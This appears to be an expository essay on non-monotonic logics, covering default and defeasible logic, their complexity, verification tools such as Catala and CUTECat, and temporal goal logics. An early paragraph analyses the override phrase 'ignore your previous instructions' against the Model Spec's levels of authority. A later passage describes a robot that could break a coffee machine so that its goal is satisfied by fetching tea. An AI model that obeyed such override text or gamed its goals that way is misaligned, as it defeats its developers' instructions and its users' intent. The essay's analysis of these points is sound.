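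Not every implicature from above should have this effect. If the developer writes "Answer questions about opening hours" and a user asks where to park, the developer may have implied that the assistant should stick to opening hours, but more probably never thought about parking. The model has to decide, as the doorkeeper did, whether the author considered the other cases and left them out on purpose. A user who claims that the developer didn't mean to exclude parking can at most offer evidence of what the developer meant, because he can't cancel someone else's implicature.

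The spirit of an instruction can also create exceptions to it. If the developer wrote "Never send visitors to the side door" and a user reports that the front entrance is on fire, the assistant should tell the user about the side door. This is so even though the user doesn't outrank the developer and the developer mentioned no exception. A formal encoding would have to state that fires matter and include a rule or priority that uses this fact. OpenAI leaves both to the model's judgement, which makes the Model Spec much shorter and much harder to check than an equivalent program.

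A user who types "ignore your previous instructions" is like Horty's Captain, who tells a soldier to ignore the Major. The user's message does not order any particular action that the developer has forbidden, so a system that compared only the actions required might find nothing to rank. The Model Spec's levels of authority also need to cover instructions about other instructions, much as Horty's remedy stops the Captain from disabling the Major's order.

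The levels do not solve the order puzzle. Suppose OpenAI had a system-level rule that the model must add a two-sentence warning whenever it states the dose of a medicine. A developer has told the model to answer in a single sentence, and a user asks how much of a painkiller to take. Stating the dose with the warning breaks the developer's instruction, and stating it without the warning breaks OpenAI's rule. Refusing to state the dose leaves only the user's request unmet, and the user ranks lowest. Most people would want the model to give both the dose and the warning, but a model that tried to satisfy the higher levels first, as Hansen's procedure does, would not tell the user how much to take.

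## What it costs to compute the consequences

The doorkeeper had two defaults when he worked through Ana's case in default logic, so he had four guesses to check. Each additional default doubles that number, so fifty defaults give about a quadrillion guesses. Better methods skip most of them, but there seem to be limits to how many can be skipped, and complexity theorists have worked out these limits for the main non-monotonic logics.

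Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the input. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the length. In NP, every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding it may take far longer. Suppose a host wants to know whether her wedding guests can sit at ten tables with no two enemies at the same table. She can quickly check any seating plan she is given, so the problem is in NP. In coNP, every "no" answer has such evidence. Nobody has proved that any problem in NP or coNP lies outside P, but most computer scientists believe that the hardest ones do.

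Problems on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy involve one search nested inside another. Suppose a host asks whether she can seat her family so that the other guests cannot then be seated without a quarrel. To verify even one seating plan for her family, she has to check that every arrangement of the other guests leads to a quarrel. Her question is in the class Σ₂ᵖ. The opposite question, whether the other guests can be seated peacefully however she seats her family, is in Π₂ᵖ. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

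### Choosing defaults and checking the choice

*The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic* (Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues, 2008) traces the computational complexity of default logic to finding a candidate for an extension and then testing what follows from it.

Candidates multiply quickly. Suppose n visitors arrive in Ben's position, each with one default for letting him in and one for keeping him out. If aᵢ means that visitor i is to be admitted, we can shorten these to

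: aᵢ / aᵢ and : ¬aᵢ / ¬aᵢ

One visitor gives two extensions. Two visitors give four, because either choice about the first can be combined with either choice about the second, and n visitors give 2ⁿ. Ten visitors therefore give 1,024 extensions, and thirty give more than a billion. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (Thomas and Vollmer, 2010) gives an upper bound of 2ⁿ extensions for a theory with n defaults, which is the number of subsets of those defaults. This bound is slightly loose, since a single default never yields two extensions, but the growth is still exponential.

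A large number of extensions is not hard to deal with if the choices are independent. To find out about the seventh visitor, the doorkeeper need only look at the seventh pair of defaults. The trouble starts when other rules connect the pairs. Suppose a meeting needs at least one of visitors 1, 2 and 3. The doorkeeper can write

¬a₁ : ¬a₂ / a₃

If he guesses that all three stay out, this default applies and gives a₃. That contradicts the guess, so the guess is not an extension. If he lets in any of the three, the default doesn't rule out his guess. Similar defaults can require that at least one of three visitors stay out. With many overlapping conditions of both kinds, an extension exists exactly when some guest list satisfies them all, and finding such a list is a well-known NP-complete problem. Beyersdorff and colleagues use essentially this construction.

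So far the doorkeeper can check any guess easily, because every formula is a single letter or its negation. If the facts and defaults contain long formulas built with "and", "or" and "not", he may have to search through many situations to learn whether a justification is consistent with what he accepts. His search through the guesses then includes a search through situations for each guess.

In 1992 Georg Gottlob and, independently, Stillman, in *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics*, proved that deciding whether a default theory has an extension is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as is credulous reasoning, and that sceptical reasoning is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Stillman showed that deciding whether an extension exists is this hard even when all the defaults are semi-normal. Theories with only normal defaults always have an extension, but he found that credulous and sceptical reasoning are no easier for them.

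### Which connectives cause the cost

Beyersdorff and colleagues asked what happens if the formulas in a theory may contain only certain connectives. They classified every possible selection. The main cases are as follows, with each class meaning "complete for that class":

| Connectives allowed | Is there an extension? | Credulous reasoning | Sceptical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and" with "not" | Σ₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ |
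| "and", "or", and a constant for falsehood | Δ₂ᵖ | Δ₂ᵖ | Δ₂ᵖ |
| "and" with "or" | always exactly one | coNP | coNP |
| "not" alone | NP | NP | coNP |
| "and" alone, or "or" alone | always exactly one | P | P |
| none | always exactly one | NL | NL |

Δ₂ᵖ contains problems solvable with a polynomial number of NP searches, run one after another and not nested. NL lies within P and includes the problem of deciding whether you can drive from one place to another through one-way streets.

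The fragments with exactly one extension are of little use to the doorkeeper. Without negation or a constant for falsehood, no formula can contradict another, so nothing ever blocks a default. He can write "admit a visitor who has a badge", but an alarm can't stop the rule from applying. Thomas and Vollmer mention a variant that allows negation only in front of justifications, which is where exceptions go. If "and" and "or" are also available, deciding whether an extension exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as in full default logic.

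Restricting the shape of formulas helps more. Thomas and Vollmer report results by Chapdelaine, Hermann and Schnoor for theories in which every formula is a conjunction of clauses with at most two literals each. (A literal is a letter or its negation, and a clause joins literals with "or".) The doorkeeper's rules have this form. The fact that fires prevent admission, F → P, can be written as the clause ¬F ∨ P, and the justification A ∧ ¬F is two clauses of one literal each. Credulous reasoning in such theories is NP-complete and sceptical reasoning is coNP-complete. The doorkeeper can quickly check a guess about which defaults to apply, so the only hard part is choosing them.

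### Maher's linear-time algorithm

Defeasible logic avoids the choice as well. Maher proves that a computer can find every conclusion of a propositional theory in time proportional to the number of symbols in it. His algorithm works by crossing things out:

1. Rewrite the theory so that it has no defeaters and no priorities, and give every strict rule a defeasible copy.
2. Put the facts on a list of conclusions to process, along with a note of every literal that facts and strict rules clearly cannot establish.
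3. Take a conclusion off the list. If it establishes a literal, delete that literal from the conditions of every rule. If it establishes that a literal is unprovable, delete every rule that has the literal as a condition. Conclusions from facts and strict rules alone also affect the strict rules, while merely defeasible ones affect only the defeasible rules.
4. When a rule has no conditions left, record that there is a reason for its conclusion. When the last rule for a literal disappears, record that there is no reason for it.
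5. After each such record, compare the literal with its opposite. If there is a reason for one and none for the other, the first is provable, as long as strict reasoning has not established the second. If there are reasons for both, neither is provable, unless strict reasoning settles the matter. Add any new conclusion to the list.
6. Stop when the list is empty.

Ben's case shows how this works. To keep it short, we can leave out obligations and use the letter R, "the no-badge rule is in force", instead of a priority:

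- B ⇒ A
- ¬B, R ⇒ ¬A
- ⇒ R
- E ⇒ ¬R
- E ⇒ A

The facts are ¬B and E. Deleting them from the conditions turns the second rule into R ⇒ ¬A and the last two into ⇒ ¬R and ⇒ A. No rule supports B, so B is unprovable and we can delete the first rule. There are now reasons for both R and ¬R, so neither is provable, and we can also delete the no-badge rule, which depends on R. No remaining rule supports ¬A and one supports A, so A is provable and Ben comes in.

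The algorithm never undoes a deletion, so it deletes each rule and each condition at most once. Linked lists let it find the next item to delete without searching the whole theory. The rewriting in step 1 lengthens the theory only by constant factors, which *Representation results for defeasible logic* gives as 3 for putting the theory into a normal form, 4 for removing priorities and 3 for removing defeaters.

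Maher gives several reasons why this is possible. A literal conflicts only with its own opposite, so we can tell in advance which rules can compete. The priorities are fixed, which makes them easy to compile away. The logic also doesn't detect loops. Given only the rule "if p, then p", it cannot show that p is unprovable, and it also leaves the three circular instructions about doors unsettled. Maher expects a version that does detect loops to take quadratic time. The biggest reduction in work comes from letting two conflicting rules of equal rank cancel each other, whereas default logic would create two extensions to explore.

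In exchange for this speed, the doorkeeper can express less. He cannot record that Dee has either a badge or an escort, or compare alternative ways of satisfying his instructions. To state that two particular acts exclude each other, he must write extra rules, whereas a default theory can contain any formula as a fact. These limits seem tolerable for a list of instructions about visitors but would be serious for a timetable. Governatori and colleagues proved that their deontic version, which handles obligations and permissions, is also linear.

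The main formalisms compare as follows when rules contain no variables:

| Formalism | Question | Worst case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumscription | Does the sentence hold in every minimal model? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Eiter and Gottlob, reported by Thomas and Vollmer |
| Default logic | Is it in some extension? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Gottlob; Stillman |
| Default logic | Is it in every extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Gottlob; Stillman |
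| Answer set programming | Is it in every answer set? | coNP-hard | Maher |
| Defeasible logic | Is the literal provable? | linear time | Maher |

Circumscription also requires a nested search. To show that a sentence does not follow, one has to find a model in which it is false and then check that no smaller model exists. In answer set programming, it is enough to find one answer set that does not contain the sentence. If no rule has "or" in its conclusion, a computer can check a proposed answer set in polynomial time, so deciding whether a sentence follows is no harder than coNP. If rules can have "or" in their conclusions, checking an answer set requires a second search, as in circumscription.

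### Rules with variables

A rule such as "admit X if X has a badge" uses a variable to cover every visitor. Most software that computes the consequences of such rules grounds them, replacing the variables with every possible combination of names. If a program has r rules with at most v variables each, and there are d names, naive grounding produces up to about r × dᵛ rules. *Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics* (2025) states this bound in general form. With a thousand names, the badge rule has a thousand copies because it has one variable. A rule with three variables, such as "keep X out while Y is in the lobby, if X and Y are opponents in lawsuit Z", has a billion.

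Good grounding programs leave out copies whose conditions can never hold, so five lawsuits would cause no difficulty. When many combinations are possible, other methods may help. *Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem* (2026) compares the usual approach, grounding first and solving afterwards, with alternatives that include lazy grounding and body-decoupled grounding. Lazy grounding creates a copy of a rule only when the solver needs it. Body-decoupled grounding rewrites the program so that the computer can ground the conditions of a rule separately. It does worse than ordinary grounding on rules with few conditions, so users apply it to selected parts of a program. *Diminution* (2025) proposes grounding with only some of the names, such as those of today's visitors. If the selection meets certain conditions, every answer set of the smaller program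 is part of an answer set of the full one.

Defeasible logic also no longer runs in linear time when rules contain variables, because the algorithm is linear in the length of the grounded theory. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (Maher, Tachmazidis and colleagues, 2020) shows that inference with variables is EXPTIME-complete for a new version of the logic, so the time can grow exponentially with the length of the theory. This exponential growth comes from the number of variables in a rule. If the rules stay the same and only the list of visitors grows, the time grows polynomially.

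Even polynomial growth can make computation impractical, particularly for negative conclusions. Suppose a visitor has an escort if any member of staff has signed her in at any desk. One signature proves that she has an escort, but to prove that she has none, the doorkeeper must check every combination of staff member and desk. In general, each negative conclusion requires checking Nᵏ copies of a rule, where N is the number of names and k is the number of variables that occur only in the rule's conditions. With 100,000 names and three such variables, that is 10¹⁵ copies.

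Maher and colleagues designed their logic to avoid these proofs of failure. It works in three passes:

1. List everything that follows from the facts and strict rules.
2. List everything that has some support, by applying all the rules except defeaters and ignoring conflicts, unless the first list contains the opposite.
3. Derive the defeasible conclusions. A contrary rule fails if one of its conditions is missing from the second list.

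The computer only has to look for an item on a finished list, which takes little computation. However, an item can be on the second list even if a conflicting rule later prevents its proof. R, for example, is on the list because the rule ⇒ R supports it. The no-badge rule therefore does not count as failing, and since nothing ranks the escort rule above it, Ben's admission no longer follows. His exclusion doesn't follow either, because R is not provable. In this logic, switching a rule off with an atom stops it from establishing anything, but the rule can still block others, so the doorkeeper also has to add a priority.

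Maher and colleagues prove that for every theory in the old logic, some theory in the new one has the same conclusions, but they do not provide a translation. They also prove that this is not always possible when people can add further rules, as managers often do.

In full first-order logic, with no fixed list of names, grounding may never end. All three questions about default logic are then undecidable, as Beyersdorff and colleagues note, so no program can answer them correctly in every case. Defeasible logic does somewhat better, because a program can list its proofs one by one. If a conclusion follows, its proof will eventually appear, but if it doesn't, the search may never end. Default logic doesn't allow even this, because applying a default requires showing that something is consistent, and no program can list all the consistent sentences of first-order logic.

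### Worst cases and running times

These results describe how the difficulty of the hardest inputs grows with their length, not how many seconds a program will take, and instructions that people write for each other are rarely among the hardest inputs. In 2001 Maher complained that the expressive languages had not led to any practical applications in non-monotonic reasoning. Answer set programming has since become a widely used tool for solving problems, according to *Diminution*, although its complexity has not changed. Grounding is now often the obstacle for its users. *Diminution* reports that answer set programs for planning mostly fail with only a few hundred objects, because grounding the rules takes too long.

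A good worst-case bound can also make a program look faster than it is. Delores, an implementation of Maher's algorithm, was very fast on large, simple theories without defeaters or priorities, and its running times were consistent with the linear bound. But Maher reports that the rewriting in step 1 slows the program down by a large constant factor, which a linear bound doesn't show.

Maher and colleagues tested their newer logic on reports of adverse drug reactions to the US Food and Drug Administration. Processing four years of reports, with about 97 million facts, took 83 seconds on 16 machines. Processing twelve copies of the same data, with 1.16 billion facts, took 5 minutes and 44 seconds. They estimate that RuleRS, an earlier system, would need more than five days for the original data, but caution that the two are not directly comparable because RuleRS does not use several machines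 at once.

They had also proved that inference in defeasible logics is P-complete, which most computer scientists take as a sign that adding processors cannot speed up every case dramatically. Adding processors helped here because each report is a separate case, as each visitor usually is for the doorkeeper. The test is less informative about exceptions, because Maher and colleagues wrote the program for this one set of rules, and it had many facts to process but few conflicts to resolve. The rules mostly list what a report must contain, such as the patient's age.

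## Why rules with exceptions are hard to verify

A computer can work out almost instantly what the doorkeeper's rules require for Ana, Ben or Cy. Whether the rules are correct is another matter, and "correct" can mean three things:

1. Do the rules mean what the manager meant?
2. Do they have a stated property in every case? For example, do they keep everybody out while the alarm is ringing?
3. Does the doorkeeper follow them?

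Whether a doorkeeper complied with the rules, whether the rules have the property, and whether they are what the manager meant are separate questions, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to another. Under the defeasible rules with their original ranking, a doorkeeper who let Ben into a burning building broke no rule, even though the rule set lacked the property. The single rule "admit nobody" has the property, but it isn't what the manager meant.

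Logic alone can settle only the question about properties. A proof compares formal statements, and what the manager meant is not one. If she wrote it down as a formula, somebody would still have to check that the formula means what she meant. Compliance depends on what the doorkeeper does, so somebody has to watch him or, if the doorkeeper is a program, analyse its code.

### Proofs that do not survive an addition

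Engineers usually verify a large system in parts. Classical logic suits this because it is monotonic. If the manager proves one thing from her rules and the head of security proves another from hers, both conclusions follow from the combined rules, even if the two sets contradict each other.

Rules with exceptions offer no such guarantee. Delgrande, Schaub and Jackson (1993), in *Alternative Approaches to Default Logic*, give an example about a television that receives Channel 19 (A). The viewer turns to the theatre programme (B) if he can assume that the reception is not poor (¬C):

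A : B ∧ ¬C / B

With A as the only fact, there is one extension, and it contains B. If we add the default that Channel 19 normally has poor reception, A : C / C, there is still one extension, but it contains C and not B. Neither default is faulty. One person could prove from the first alone that the viewer watches the theatre programme, and another could prove from the second alone that the reception is poor, but only the second result holds when they combine their work.

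Reiter proved that normal defaults, unlike defaults in general, are semi-monotonic. Adding another normal default can enlarge an extension or create a new one, but never destroys one. Credulous conclusions therefore survive, because they need to hold in only one extension. But a property such as "nobody comes in during an alarm" has to hold in every extension, so a single new extension can break it. Before the manager mentioned escorts, Ben stayed out in the only extension. The escort rule created another in which he came in, even though all the defaults were normal.

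The encoder therefore has to prove the property again from the whole set whenever somebody adds a rule. Some designs limit how much a new rule can change. In Catala, the programming language for statutes, each exception belongs to the definition of a particular quantity, so a new exception can change only that quantity and others calculated from it. Proofs about the remaining quantities still hold, unless the new exception conflicts with another one and stops the whole program.

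### Replacing one part safely

People who encode rules also simplify them, and they want to check that the shorter version has the same effect. In answer set programming, two programs are equivalent if they have the same answer sets, but this is a poor test for parts of a larger program. For example, the one-rule programs "admit the visitor" and "admit the visitor unless you can establish that the alarm is ringing" both have the single answer set {A}, where A means that the visitor is admitted. If we add the fact F, that the alarm is ringing, to both programs, only the first still has A in its answer set.

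Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde (2001) introduced a stricter test in *Strongly equivalent logic programs*. Programs P and Q are strongly equivalent if P ∪ R and Q ∪ R have the same answer sets for every program R. An encoder can then replace P with Q inside any larger program without changing the answer sets, even if more rules are added later.

There are infinitely many programs R to try, but nobody has to try them. Lifschitz and colleagues proved that two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when their rules, read as formulas, are equivalent in the logic of here-and-there. In this logic a situation is a pair of sets of atoms (H, T), where everything in H is also in T. One can think of T as the doorkeeper's guess about what he will end up accepting, and of H as what he has established so far. The truth conditions are:

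- An atom p is true if p is in H.
- ¬p is true if p is not in T.
- "If φ, then ψ" is true if it holds in the pair (H, T) and also holds classically in T.

In classical logic, ¬F → A and ¬A → F both mean "the alarm is ringing or the visitor is to be admitted". As program rules, they differ. The first lets a program infer that the visitor is to be admitted when there is no sign of an alarm, while the second lets it infer that the alarm is ringing when there is no sign that the visitor is to be admitted. The logic of here-and-there distinguishes the two formulas. When H is empty and T contains only A, the first formula is false, because ¬F is true (F is not in T) but A is false (A is not in H). The second is true, because A is in T and ¬A is therefore false.

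With n atoms there are 3ⁿ such pairs, since each atom is in both sets, in T alone or in neither. A program with three atoms needs only 27 checks. The logic of here-and-there is monotonic and has known identities and rules of deduction, which *Strong Equivalence Made Easy* lists among its advantages. One can therefore prove strong equivalence without checking every pair, by deriving each program's rules from the other's. *Automated Verification of Equivalence Properties in Advanced Logic Programs* (2023) uses a small program with the rules q → p and (¬p ∧ q) → ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. The second rule follows from the first, so the encoder can delete it from any program that contains the first.

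In *Here and There with Arithmetic*, Lifschitz (2021) extends the method to programs that calculate with integers and warns that some results may seem counterintuitive. For example, one rule in the paper is not strongly equivalent to the empty program, so deleting it can make a difference even though it looks trivial.

Strong equivalence can also be stricter than an encoder needs. Suppose one program contains "open the front door or the side door", and another contains "open the front door unless the side door is to be open" and "open the side door unless the front door is to be open". The two programs have the same answer sets whatever facts we add about the doors. But if we add the rules "if the front door is to be open, open the side door too" and the reverse, the first program's only answer set has both doors open, and the second program has no answer set. The programs are therefore interchangeable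 if only the facts vary, but not if the manager may add rules.

Strong equivalence doesn't show that a property still holds after a rule is added. If P and Q are strongly equivalent and a new rule makes a property of P fail, the same property fails for Q.

### Writing down what one has already concluded

Mathematicians save work by proving a lemma once and then using it as if it were a premise. Doing this in default logic can change the results even if nobody adds a rule or learns anything new. David Makinson's example, which Delgrande and colleagues discuss, needs only two defaults:

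: p / p and p ∨ q : ¬p / ¬p

Let p mean that there is a meeting in the building today and q that there is a fire drill. The doorkeeper normally assumes that there is a meeting. If he knows that there is "a meeting or a drill", he assumes that there is no meeting, because people only put it so vaguely when they are announcing a drill. He can check his guesses with and without p ∨ q among the facts:

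| Defaults he guesses will apply | No facts | p ∨ q as a fact |
|---|---|---|
| neither | fails | fails |
| the first | extension with p | extension with p |
| the second | fails | extension with ¬p and q |
| both | fails | fails |

With no facts, the second default cannot apply on its own because it needs p ∨ q. If he guesses ¬p, he has to discard the first default, and then he has no grounds for p ∨ q. The only extension contains p and therefore p ∨ q, so he can sceptically conclude that there is a meeting or a drill.

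Suppose he writes p ∨ q in the log, and his colleague on the night shift takes it as a fact. She can now apply the second default to get ¬p, and from ¬p and p ∨ q she derives q. She then has one extension with p and another with ¬p, so she can no longer conclude that there is a meeting. The day shift's only reason to believe p ∨ q was p, but the log doesn't record that.

A consequence relation is cumulative if adding a conclusion to the premises never changes what follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides this property into cautious monotony, which rules out losing other conclusions, and its converse, cut, which rules out gaining new ones. Makinson's example violates cautious monotony, since p follows before the conclusion is added but not after.

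Delgrande and colleagues show that the failure can also come from the rules that a conclusion blocks. In a version of their example, two normal defaults conflict over whether Ben comes in, and anyone who comes in needs somebody at the desk (D) to sign him in. A third default, : ¬D / D, contradicts its own assumption, so there can be no extension unless D follows from something else. At first, the only extension is the one in which Ben comes in, because D follows only there. If the doorkeeper records D as a fact, D blocks the third default whether or not Ben comes in. There is now also an extension in which Ben stays out, so the doorkeeper can no longer sceptically conclude that he comes in.

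Brewka's *Cumulative default logic* (1991) repairs the problem by changing the logic. Antoniou, in *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, doubts this approach because reasoners then have to work with objects more complicated than plain formulas. Antoniou prefers Schaub's lemma default, which stores a conclusion as a default rather than a fact, with all the assumptions that led to it as justifications. Here the entry in the log becomes : p / p ∨ q, or "a meeting or a drill, assuming that there is a meeting". A colleague who guesses ¬p has to strike out the lemma along with the first default, so the unwanted extension does not appear. Adding a lemma default never changes a theory's extensions. This seems the better repair for instructions, since anyone reading the log can also see which assumptions the entry depends on.

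Defeasible logic handles Makinson's example without repair, though partly because it concludes less. The facts in *Defeasible Logic is Stable*, as in Maher's version, are literals, so we can't add p ∨ q itself. We can let r stand for it, with the rules ⇒ p, r ⇒ ¬p, p ⇒ r and q ⇒ r. To prove p, we have to show that r is unprovable, which requires showing that p is unprovable. The logic doesn't resolve this circularity, so it never concludes p or r, and there is no lemma to add as a fact. If we add r anyway, the rules for p and ¬p block each other, and p still doesn't follow.

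More generally, if a defeasible theory has no strict rules and its priorities contain no cycles, adding a proved literal as a fact changes none of its defeasible conclusions. The new fact can only establish the literal and rule out its opposite, which the original proof had already done.

Strict rules can make cut fail, so that recording a presumption as a fact leads to new conclusions. Suppose a visitor's card makes the doorkeeper presume that she is an inspector, and a strict rule makes every inspector a government employee. Under a defeasible rule, her company badge implies that she is not a government employee. While "inspector" is only a presumption, the strict rule counts as defeasible, and the two rules cancel each other. Once the doorkeeper records "inspector" as a fact, the strict rule applies as a strict rule, and it follows that she is a government employee. If he also has a rule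 about government employees, her admission may depend on whether he recorded his presumption.

### When the rules and the possible facts are fixed

Verification is much easier if nobody may add rules and we list in advance which facts can occur. The doorkeeper's four defeasible rules depend only on whether the visitor has a badge, whether she has an escort and whether the alarm is ringing. That makes eight cases, so a program can prove that a property holds by checking them all. With the original ranking, the property that he ought to keep everybody out during an alarm fails in two cases, Ben's and that of a visitor with both a badge and an escort. If we also rank the alarm rule above the escort rule, the property holds in all eight.

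Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases, so better tools examine groups of cases together. Tools written for one logic can also be used for another. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues (2005) translate defeasible theories into logic programs in *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming*. Under a condition called decisiveness, the theory's conclusions match the program's sceptical conclusions, so tools written for answer sets can analyse defeasible rules.

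A complete check covers only the circumstances that the vocabulary can describe. If the vocabulary has no letter for a gas leak, no case contains one, and the rules pass the check even though following them would take Ana into a building full of gas. McCarthy's catch-all condition, "something prevents admission", does not solve this, because somebody still has to state that gas leaks prevent admission. Catala programmers draw up the vocabulary before they write any rules. For the tax exemption on selling a home, they declare the people, periods, amounts and conditions that the statute refers to, often only implicitly. Merigoux and colleagues chose this order deliberately. Lawyers can at least read the declarations to see what a later check will cover, and ask what is missing.

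**Missing information.** Conclusions that rest on what the doorkeeper hasn't heard cause a different problem. He admits Ana because he knows of no alarm. Similarly, in an example from Antoniou, German football organisers prepare for a match because they know of no snow in the stadium.

We may be able to prove that Ana stays out whenever F is among the doorkeeper's facts, but the manager wants Ana to stay out whenever there is a fire. To conclude this from the proof, we need the premise that every fire puts F among the doorkeeper's facts. That premise is about smoke detectors and wiring, so analyzing the rules cannot establish it. A verifier can at most state it explicitly, so that whoever maintains the detectors knows the proof depends on them.

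The encoder can also choose what to conclude when no exception is reported. Antoniou describes no-risk reasoning, in which people adopt a conclusion because the opposite mistake would be worse, even if the conclusion isn't the most probable one, as with the presumption of innocence. Similarly, the doorkeeper could treat a dead alarm panel as a ringing alarm. He would turn away some visitors unnecessarily, and the proof would then depend on a working panel sounding the alarm whenever there is a fire.

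A visitor without a badge who says "I'm with her" supplies the fact E, and with it the exception to the rule that would have kept him out. The proof that nobody enters without a badge or an escort remains correct, but it is of little use if the doorkeeper believes everyone who claims an escort. False premises cause trouble in classical logic too, but there they can only add conclusions. In a non-monotonic logic they can also remove a prohibition, and so can a missing fact. Someone with a stolen badge could get in during an alarm by cutting the wire to the panel. This would not work with the classical rule (B ∧ ¬F) → A, because the doorkeeper would still have to establish ¬F.

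An encoder can test for this weakness if the vocabulary is fixed. She marks the facts that a visitor controls, varies them while holding the others constant, and sees whether the outcome changes. If it does, the visitor can choose the outcome, and somebody reliable should check those facts before the rules use them.

### Proving the compiler and generating the tests

Mistakes in encoded rules can be expensive. In *CUTECat*, Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024) describe the Canadian payroll system Phoenix, which caused pay problems for more than half of the country's civil servants. It was meant to save $70 million a year but led to $2.2 billion in unplanned spending.

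Merigoux and colleagues ruled out one source of error, the compiler, which translates Catala programs into a form computers can run. They described the core steps of this translation in F*, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and proved them correct. A default term with its exceptions therefore gives the same result after translation as before.

This proof covers every possible program in the core language, so unlike a proof about a particular rule set, it still holds when Parliament amends a tax law. Because it is so general, it cannot show that a particular program matches its statute. If a programmer enters $25,000 for $250,000, the compiler will preserve the mistake. Merigoux and colleagues rely on lawyers and programmers working through the text together to catch such errors, and their evaluation of Catala on French family benefits uncovered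 a bug in the official implementation.

Goutagny and colleagues, who deal with individual programs, list three kinds of bug that Catala does not prevent: ordinary failures such as division by zero, misreadings of the law, and faults in the law itself, such as contradictory exceptions or situations it doesn't cover. French administrations and others usually look for these bugs by writing test cases by hand, which is slow and can miss unusual combinations. CUTECat generates the test cases automatically using concolic execution, which combines concrete and symbolic execution.

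Their running example is an income tax of 20%, with a rate of 10% for households that earn at most $10,000 and 15% for those with three or more children. The tool could proceed as follows:

1. Run the program on an arbitrary household, say one with $100,000 and no children. The result is 20%. Record the conditions that led there: income above $10,000, and fewer than three children.
2. Reverse one condition and ask a solver for a household that fits. A household with $100,000 and three children gives 15%.
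3. Reverse the other condition instead. A household with $10,000 and no children gives 10%.
4. Reverse both. A household with $10,000 and three children triggers both exceptions, and the program stops with a conflict error.

There are no other combinations, so the tool is finished. It has found the conflict and can show a lawyer an actual household affected by it. The lawyer can see that the law provides two rates for this family without knowing any logic.

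The method works well here because laws of this kind contain no loops or recursion, so a program has only finitely many paths. The largest Catala program available, which encodes the French housing benefits, has 19,655 lines, including the text of the law. CUTECat generated 186,390 tests for it in less than seven hours of computing time. Goutagny and colleagues report that CUTECat covers every branch of the laws they tested.

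This is an impressive result and a practical answer to the problem of additions, because the whole check can be repeated overnight if proofs don't survive a new exception. But the tool can recognise only crashes, conflicts and gaps by itself. To find out whether a household that gets €212 a month should have got €221, somebody has to compare the test with the law. At a minute per test, comparing them all would take about 3,100 hours. Each test also covers only one household on a path, and a wrong formula can still give the right amount for that household.

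### Goals that change while an agent pursues them

To check whether an agent complies with its instructions, we need to describe what it does over time. Engineers often use linear temporal logic (LTL), which evaluates formulas on a trajectory, an infinite sequence of states. □p means that p is true from now on, ◇p means that p is true now or later, and ○p means that p is true in the next state. LTL is monotonic, so adding another requirement with "and" can only rule out trajectories. An exception has to allow trajectories that the original rule excluded, so adding one requires replacing the original formula.

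*Non-monotonic Temporal Logics for Goal Specification* (Baral and Zhao) extends LTL to handle goals that people later relax. In that system, the person writing a goal has to declare in advance whether an exception will be weak or strong. A weak exception only stops a requirement from applying, as the manager's "I am not saying the others must stay out" does, while a strong one requires the opposite. People rarely know in advance which kind they will need, and *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics that Facilitate Elaboration Tolerant Revision of Goals* (Baral and Zhao, 2008) removes the need to declare it.

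In the newer system, ER-LTL, each rule has a precondition, a requirement and a label to which later rules can attach exceptions. A translation then turns the whole set into one LTL formula. A rule "normally, if f, then g" with the exception "if h, then k" becomes

(f ∧ ¬h → g) ∧ (f ∧ h → k)

For a weak exception, k is a formula that is always true, so nothing is required when h holds. The translation works only if no label depends on itself, which excludes circular exceptions.

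In their main example, John asks the robot in his office for coffee: ◇(coffee ∧ ◇back). He then remembers that the machine may be broken, in which case tea will do. He adds one rule that makes the part about coffee open to revision and another for the exception, and the translation becomes

◇((¬broken → coffee) ∧ (broken → tea) ∧ ◇back)

A colleague tells him that a new machine may have arrived, so he adds an exception to the exception. Finally, he adds that any tea should be very hot and come with sugar. He never retracts anything, and after each addition the robot has an ordinary LTL formula to plan with.

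That formula still needs checking, because it requires tea if the machine is broken when the robot gets the drink, whoever broke it. If tea is easier to fetch, the robot could break the machine itself, bring tea and satisfy the formula. John would have to add a goal that forbids this.

A rule's meaning also depends on where its exception attaches. In another of their examples, the goal □p acquires an exception for ◇q, becoming equivalent to ◇q ∨ □p. If p means that the side door is shut and q that the alarm is ringing, the door can be left open today as long as the alarm rings next month. Whoever wrote the rule presumably wants □(¬q → p), which allows an open door only while the alarm is ringing. This requires attaching the exception to p inside the □, rather than to the whole goal.

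Baral and Zhao also identify additions whose effect is predictable. A new weak exception makes the goal easier to satisfy, so an agent that complied before still complies, but a property that followed from the goal may no longer follow. A new top-level rule makes the goal harder to satisfy, so every property that followed from it still follows, but the agent may no longer comply. (Both results assume that the new rule has a fresh label and that negation doesn't reverse its effect.) An encoder who knows which kind of rule she has added therefore has to recheck only the properties or only the agent's compliance. An exception that replaces one requirement with another, as John's replaces coffee with tea, may make the goal neither easier nor harder to satisfy, and then she has to recheck both.

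The paper gives definitions and worked examples but no experiments. Translation into LTL is harder for the temporal version of answer set programming, which has working software. *Past-present temporal programs over finite traces* (Cabalar, Diéguez and colleagues, 2023) shows that it is possible if the conditions of every rule concern only the past and present, and its conclusion only the present, as in "if a visitor has signed in and has not signed out since, she counts as inside". The translation first requires each atom to be true exactly when some rule supports it. This is not enough if two atoms support each other, as when a doorkeeper concludes that Ana is inside because she is on the list, and that she is on the list because she is inside. A further formula therefore requires any such circle to have support from outside the circle.

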